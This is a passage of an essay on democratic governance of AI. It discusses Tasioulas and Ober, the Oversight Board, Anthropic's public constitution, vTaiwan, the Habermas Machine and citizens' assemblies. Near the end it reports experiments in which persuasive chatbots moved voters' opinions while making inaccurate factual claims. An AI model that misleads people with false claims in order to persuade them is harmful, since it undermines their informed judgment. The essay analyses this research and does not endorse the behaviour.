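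Workers' interests may also differ from the public's. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The board was supposed to put its mission ahead of profit, while many employees had a financial stake in the company. Board seats for employees would also do little for content moderators who work for outside contractors.

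### What AI companies have offered

The Oversight Board now wants to take its model to AI companies. In July, Bell (2026) reported in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* that the board was trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, board member Nossel (2026) drew on her experience there to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. On 1 October, the board released *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to people building AI. The board still works on Meta too, and on 20 October its co-chairs issued a statement on the company's handling of elections (Oversight Board, 2026).

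AI companies have called for outside organisations to work inside them and evaluate their systems. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomes this but sets conditions, such as that the companies must not own or govern the evaluators or make payment depend on their findings. Such evaluators could better inform the public, as Tasioulas wants experts to do, but the companies would still make the decisions.

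Anthropic went further in 2023 by asking members of the public what values a chatbot should follow. It trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. With a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project, it recruited about 1,000 Americans to help draft one. They voted online on short statements about how AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept the statements that had support across different groups of opinion and turned them into principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. The company then trained a small model on each list. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias.

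The public's answers didn't bind Anthropic, which treated the exercise as research. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, the company said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. The participants voted on the statements without discussing them with one another, so this wasn't deliberation in Tasioulas's sense. Keeping only what different groups agreed on makes it easier to write a coherent list, but it leaves out the disputes that a democracy most needs to settle.

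In the same year, OpenAI ran a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways of consulting the public. It gave no one outside OpenAI a vote on what the company did. Landemore advised the programme, according to her profile on The Conversation.

### Limits agreed among the labs

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass human abilities. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

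Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026). He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of a model's capability and that labs could easily game it. He also thought that relying on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well.

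Tasioulas doesn't seem to have commented on this exchange, so applying his test of who decides extends his argument and isn't his own view. Kaplan's objections are mostly technical, and experts should settle them. But how far AI should be allowed to surpass us and which safeguards are adequate are value judgments, like the cut-off for bail. Under the proposal as reported, the labs would make those judgments for everyone else, which looks a lot like de facto governing power. The promise of "human control" doesn't help much, because a superintelligence that obeyed a few executives would also be under human control.

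In the labs' defence, voters can still demand a stricter limit than the one companies place on themselves, and a voluntary limit may come sooner than a law. Tasioulas welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments at Bletchley, so he might well accept this one as a stopgap. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law. If the labs need a government's permission to do this, legislators could ask for a say in the limits in return.

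### Global rules without global citizens

A democracy can make laws only for its own territory, but AI companies operate across the world, and no global citizenry exists to control them. Tasioulas approaches this problem through *Digital Empires* (2023), by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. She describes an American model of digital regulation driven by markets, a Chinese one driven by the state and a European one driven by rights. She predicts that the United States will move towards the European model, partly to form a coalition of liberal democracies against the spread of the Chinese model.

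Tasioulas replies that countries can cooperate without adopting any of the three models in full. Classical democracy demands less than liberal democracy, so more countries could accept it as a basis for common rules:

- The US and the EU could agree as democracies while still differing over free speech and markets.
- Hungary could take part as a state that claimed to be democratic but rejected liberalism.
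- India could take part despite what he calls illiberal attitudes on matters such as privacy and religious freedom.
- China might come to accept it too. He cites the philosopher Jiwei Ci, who expects an increasingly democratic Chinese society to demand a share in political power.

Ober and Tasioulas would also allow international institutions to bind states only where AI threatened people's well-being or self-government and no state could deal with the threat alone.

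Bradford's prediction has fared badly so far. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and that December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The European Commission proposed delaying some of the strictest parts of the EU's AI Act. If the US and the EU are converging, they are moving towards lighter regulation.

But Tasioulas's alternative hasn't done much better. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China, India and the EU signed a joint statement, while the United States and Britain refused. Whether a government was democratic or liberal doesn't explain whether it signed. Ober and Tasioulas concede that the "safety" framing they dislike may have helped bring China to the Bletchley summit. An explicitly democratic framing would probably have kept it away. China shows little sign of the political opening Ci describes,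 and in 2025 it proposed a global AI organisation of its own.

Hungary has changed the most, since its voters ended Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power in April 2026. The result fits Ober's view that an illiberal state can still be democratic, at least in that voters could remove the government, but it also leaves Tasioulas without his European example.

### Can democracy do without liberalism?

The 2024 white paper complicates this strategy. In it, Ober and Tasioulas write that the political purpose they draw from Aristotle "requires both democracy and a form of liberalism", and that liberal democracy is the best kind of regime in today's conditions.

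The two texts can be read as consistent. Both treat democracy and liberalism as separate ideas, and the white paper accepts that illiberal democracies exist. Someone can think liberal democracy is best and still look for partners among democracies that fall short of it. On this reading, the white paper describes a good society, and the Engelsberg essay describes the minimum that countries need to share to cooperate.

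Classical democracy and liberalism can lead to different common rules. Suppose a government, with the support of most voters, wants to use AI to score people's everyday conduct but leaves their political rights alone. Ober and Tasioulas criticise China's social credit policy for failing to respect people's choices about their own lives, and that criticism would still apply if voters had approved the scheme. Classical democracy alone doesn't obviously rule it out, so a global agreement based only on classical democracy might have to allow it. To forbid the scheme, the parties would need some of the liberalism that Tasioulas hoped they could leave aside.

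The white paper also says that a constitution can make it hard for a vote to overturn the conditions of democracy. That partly answers the worry about hostile majorities, but in many countries the people who enforce the constitution are the supreme court judges Tasioulas objects to.

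## How citizens would take part, and whether it works

Taking final decisions about AI away from companies and experts helps only if citizens have a workable way to make them. Ober and Tasioulas look for one in ancient Athens, which had about 30,000 citizens in Aristotle's time.

### The Athenian model

Athens left local matters to its 139 districts, called demes. For everything else, a Council of 500 set the agenda. The Athenians picked its members by lot from men over 30 to serve for one year, and every deme sent someone every year. Nobody could serve more than twice, so a large share of citizens, including Socrates, sat on the Council at some point. Ten teams of 50, each with men from the coast, the interior and the city, took turns presiding.

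The Assembly made the decisions. It met outdoors 40 times a year, with 6,000 to 8,000 citizens arriving at dawn. A herald announced each item with the Council's recommendation, if it had one. Any citizen could speak for or against it or propose an amendment, but few did. The others cheered, or shouted down speakers who clearly didn't know the subject, while the presiding councilmen listened for a proposal that could win wide support. The Assembly then voted by show of hands, often almost unanimously. Ober and Tasioulas think the votes were so close to unanimous because support built up behind good options during the debate. It could also be that some people were afraid to vote openly against their neighbours, which a secret ballot would prevent.

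The two men reject Athens's exclusion of women and its use of public slaves, but they keep the lottery, local decisions on local matters, and an assembly open to every citizen. The hard part is doing this at a modern scale. At least one Athenian citizen in five attended a typical Assembly, and the same share of Britain's electorate would be nearly ten million people.

### The jobs for AI

They hope AI can close that gap. A tool could sort issues by whom they affect most and moderate a debate among those people. When an issue affected too many people for that, the tool could draw a random sample to serve as an advisory council. The council would be a mini-public, a small group that deliberates on behalf of a larger one, as in Landemore's work. AI would brief the council and then give every citizen in a larger assembly the same information, in whatever form suited them. It would also circulate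 rival proposals and measure how many people supported each one and how strongly, until one was ready for a vote. People would monitor the tools and take responsibility for them.

Some of these jobs are easier to hand over to AI than others. Drawing names at random does not need AI, and organisers have more trouble with people who decline the invitation. Deciding who is "most affected" is the kind of value judgment Tasioulas wants to reserve for citizens. A bail tool affects defendants, their children and possible victims, and using a program to rank those groups would settle much of the argument before citizens could discuss it.

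Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that measuring how strongly people feel invites them to exaggerate. They also doubt that anyone can directly compare the strength of one person's preference with another's.

### Why AI shouldn't decide for us

Measuring support also comes close to letting AI work out what the public wants and treating the answer as a decision, which Tasioulas rejects. In his Engelsberg Ideas essay, he objects that such a system would count preferences instead of considered judgments, need no debate, and leave nobody accountable.

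Researchers have begun to build systems of roughly this kind. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* explores "digital twins" that learn a voter's political preferences, using data from Brazil's 2022 election. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further and delegates deliberation to AI representatives, because people have limited time to read and write.

Better technology could weaken some of his objections. A twin might learn its owner's considered judgments, and twins might argue with one another before they voted. The objection about accountability would remain, because the owners still wouldn't have decided anything. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, also point out that people can't change their minds by meeting an opponent if a program goes in their place.

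### Taiwan's experiment

Tasioulas's own evidence that digital tools can help comes from Taiwan. In the summer of 2015, g0v, a network of volunteer programmers, ran a four-week consultation on how to regulate Uber, using an online tool called Pol.is. Participants write short statements and vote on other people's but can't reply to them, which leaves little room for quarrels. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements have support across the groups. About 3,000 people took part, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, and the points they agreed on helped set the agenda for a live-streamed public meeting that August.

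MIT Technology Review reported that seven statements won almost universal approval, including one that said drivers should be free to join several fleets and platforms. Audrey Tang took the seven into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted new regulations along those lines. But Uber still suspended its service for two months in early 2017 after the government raised its fines, and the two sides fought over the rules again in 2019.

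The Uber case is the best known from vTaiwan, g0v's platform for discussing proposed laws. Democracy Technologies, citing vTaiwan's own website, reports that the platform handled 26 issues between 2015 and 2018 and that 80 per cent of them led to decisive government action. vTaiwan's influence on national law then faded. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung notes that the process favours educated, tech-savvy people and that the government can refuse to discuss an issue there.

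Tasioulas calls Pol.is the Taiwanese government's platform, but volunteers ran vTaiwan and an American start-up made the software. Ministers therefore had no duty to use vTaiwan, which helps to explain why it faded. He also says it shows the potential of digital tools for "mass participatory democracy". But 3,000 volunteers are about one in 8,000 of Taiwan's people, and voting on statements involves little deliberation. *Sorting a Public?* found that the algorithm split participants into camps for and against Uber, although their comments were more nuanced. Still, the government changed its rules afterwards, which is more than most experiments with AI and deliberation have achieved.

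### The Habermas Machine

Pol.is can find a statement that people agree on, but it can't write one. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that can. The team, at Google DeepMind, called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. They tested it with 5,734 people in the UK.

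In groups of about five, participants each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system used those predictions as votes to pick the leading drafts. The participants then ranked these drafts themselves, criticised the winner and ranked a revised set.

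To compare the machine with people, the team made one person in each of 75 groups the mediator, with a bonus for statements the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. In the main experiments, agreement within groups rose by about eight points on a scale where zero is an even split and 100 is unanimity, but it didn't change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of participants on average, but their opinions had a weight of about 36 per cent in the machine's revised statements.

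The results may owe more to the procedure than to the AI. The human mediators weren't professionals, and when one of them outperformed the AI, the group's views converged in much the same way.

The team also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who resembled the UK population in age, ethnicity and other respects. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for easier asylum rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change. But the participants heard no experts, and the machine can't check facts, so they reached agreement without the information that Tasioulas thinks citizens need. They also never spoke to one another and had no decision to make.

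A later experiment gave people a real decision and had weaker results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide a charity budget of $7,200 after five-minute text chats. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement or make participation more equal, but they shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. People still preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they felt more included. They also trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI was steering the result.

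This doesn't refute the earlier study, because five minutes is very short and running a live chat is a different job from drafting statements. But it does mean nobody should judge an AI moderator by asking participants whether the process felt fair. Using AI may also keep some people away. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI helped to run it.

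### A citizens' assembly on AI

Conventional assemblies, where people meet face to face and question experts, have discussed AI too. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council, 60 people selected by lot spent three weekends discussing what the EU should do about it. The EU's institutions had already reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel's advice could at most affect how governments carried out the Act.

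An assembly can achieve much more when a decision follows it. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament called a referendum, and in May 2018 voters approved the change by about two to one. This is close to what Ober and Tasioulas have in mind, where a small group studies the question and everyone votes on it. But the Irish referendum was a yes-or-no question, and few questions about AI are that simple.

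### Do citizens know enough?

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that most voters know too little to hold power over other people. A single vote almost never changes the result, so voters have little reason to learn. He has suggested that everyone could vote and take a short quiz on political facts. Statisticians would then estimate how the same public would have voted if well informed.

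Sortition largely solves the problem of incentives, but only for the people selected. Someone with one of 60 seats has a real chance of affecting the outcome, and has several days and expert help to learn the subject. In Ober and Tasioulas's model, everyone else votes too, and would have to rely on the panel's advice and an AI briefing.

Current chatbots aren't reliable enough to give that briefing on their own. Just before the US midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. Those facts should be much easier to get right than a fair summary of a dispute over AI.

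One problem with Brennan's alternative is that someone has to decide which facts belong in the quiz. Another is that the estimate would again replace a decision with a calculation. Tasioulas would also say that it denies citizens' equal standing. For anyone who believes in that equal standing, Brennan has given a good reason to inform voters better, but not to count their votes differently.

### Time and fairness

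In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, argues that broad participation takes a lot of time and money, which creates injustices of its own, and that it duplicates institutions that already govern AI. He also doubts that it would make AI fairer, since the public has moral blind spots too. He would rather make the officials and agencies that carry out policy more democratic.

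A lottery saves most people's time, and organisers can pay those who serve, as Athens eventually paid citizens to attend its Assembly. But fewer people take part, and Tasioulas thinks taking part is valuable in itself. Giving each of Britain's roughly 48 million voters one turn in a 50-year adult life would require nearly a million seats a year, or almost 10,000 panels of 100 people. Local panels could provide some of those seats, but few big decisions about AI are local. On any realistic plan, most citizens would still do little more than vote, which Ober and Tasioulas consider too passive.

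The experiments can't settle the dispute about fairness, because they measured agreement, and people can agree on something unjust. Tasioulas can fairly say that no procedure guarantees justice, but he has a harder time dismissing Himmelreich's alternative. An agency that held open hearings, published its reasons and answered to an elected parliament wouldn't be a technocracy, since citizens could hold it to account for the values it applied.

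### Publics that last

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes nearly the opposite complaint, that mini-publics require too little of people, since a panel disbands once it has reported. The essay argues that democracy depends on lasting groups such as parties, civic associations and social movements, because people who expect to deal with one another again have a reason to compromise and accept defeat.

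One example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres and child-care providers. Its members disagreed sharply when the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, but they had worked together for years and the coalition survived. The next year it helped win a large package of social legislation, with a majority of one vote in the state senate.

The essay's other example is an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors, patients and donor families argued over it for about a decade and reached a compromise that most of them could accept. They had a great deal at stake and had to keep facing one another, and they weren't a random sample. Tessler and colleagues discuss the same case in their 2026 paper, but they put the time at 20 years and treat the delay as a reason to look for faster methods. Many decisions about AI can't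 wait ten years.

Lasting groups also leave people out. For example, nobody has organised the defendants whom a bail tool will score next year, while a lottery at least gives them the same chance of a seat as everyone else. The essay accepts citizens' juries in a supporting role, so the two sides could agree to use both lasting groups and juries.

But the example of Athens supports the essay's argument. Council members served for a year and the Assembly met 40 times a year, so citizens kept working with the same people. Panels that meet for three weekends copy the Athenian lottery, but their members don't work together for nearly as long. A standing council on AI, with members serving for a year and a fixed right to put questions to parliament, would be closer to the Athenian model.

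### Keeping language models out of the decision

Lazar and Manuali object to using language models in formal democratic decisions, though not to citizens taking part. Everyone can see how a majority vote works, which gives the losers a reason to accept the result, but nobody can retrace how a model turned a thousand opinions into one statement. If the stakes were high, people would also try to manipulate the model. Lazar and Manuali suspect, too, that some statements win wide support only because they are vague. They would rather use AI outside formal decisions, to help citizens find, translate and understand information.

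Their 2024 doubts about how well models summarise long documents are now outdated. Opacity remains a problem, and Tessler and colleagues concede that it can undermine a system's legitimacy. They reply that the Habermas Machine at least counts its votes by an open rule, which designers could change to give minorities more weight. But those votes are predictions from a model that participants can't inspect.

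Ober and Tasioulas avoid the worst of this because citizens would cast the final vote themselves. But an AI tool that decided which proposals to circulate would still control what reached the vote. The Athenian Council had similar control, but its members were replaced after a year. It would be safer for the mini-public to choose the shortlist and for AI only to translate and explain it.

### Can chatbots sway voters?

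Even a tool that only explains could mislead people. Tasioulas now calls the fear of AI misinformation overblown, partly because, he says, people are if anything too sceptical of information that conflicts with their beliefs, a claim that can be tested. He also suspects that the fear is itself anti-democratic, because it treats fellow citizens as unfit to take part in politics.

Recent experiments count against the first reason. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. In a follow-up to the first of the three experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.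 Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked much better, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* tested models that argued for a candidate in the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The models had larger effects than video adverts usually do, and moved people towards the candidate they had liked less, as Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that the chatbots made less reliable factual claims when arguing for right-wing positions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since found that AI can be more persuasive than skilled human persuaders.

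These were experiments, and most people don't volunteer to argue with a political chatbot for nine minutes. Nature Asia (2025) noted that participants in the election studies also knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how much would change in a real campaign. But CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that some campaigns in the United States were already using AI text messages to hear from voters, and sometimes to persuade them.

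Tasioulas may still be right that chatbots don't explain the rise of populism, which began before people used them. But he underestimates how readily people change their minds when a chatbot gives them reasons. The problem was that some of what looked like evidence was false. People responded to it as deliberating citizens should respond to evidence, so the results needn't lower anyone's opinion of voters.

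This matters more for his own proposal than for elections. Rival campaigns can answer each other's chatbots, but he and Ober want AI to act as a "trusted expert" that gives every citizen the same curated information. If that information were slightly biased, it could move the whole electorate in the same direction. Citizens' assemblies guard against this by letting members question experts who disagree. An AI briefing could also expose citizens to disagreement if groups on each side of an issue wrote their own versions and every citizen received them all.
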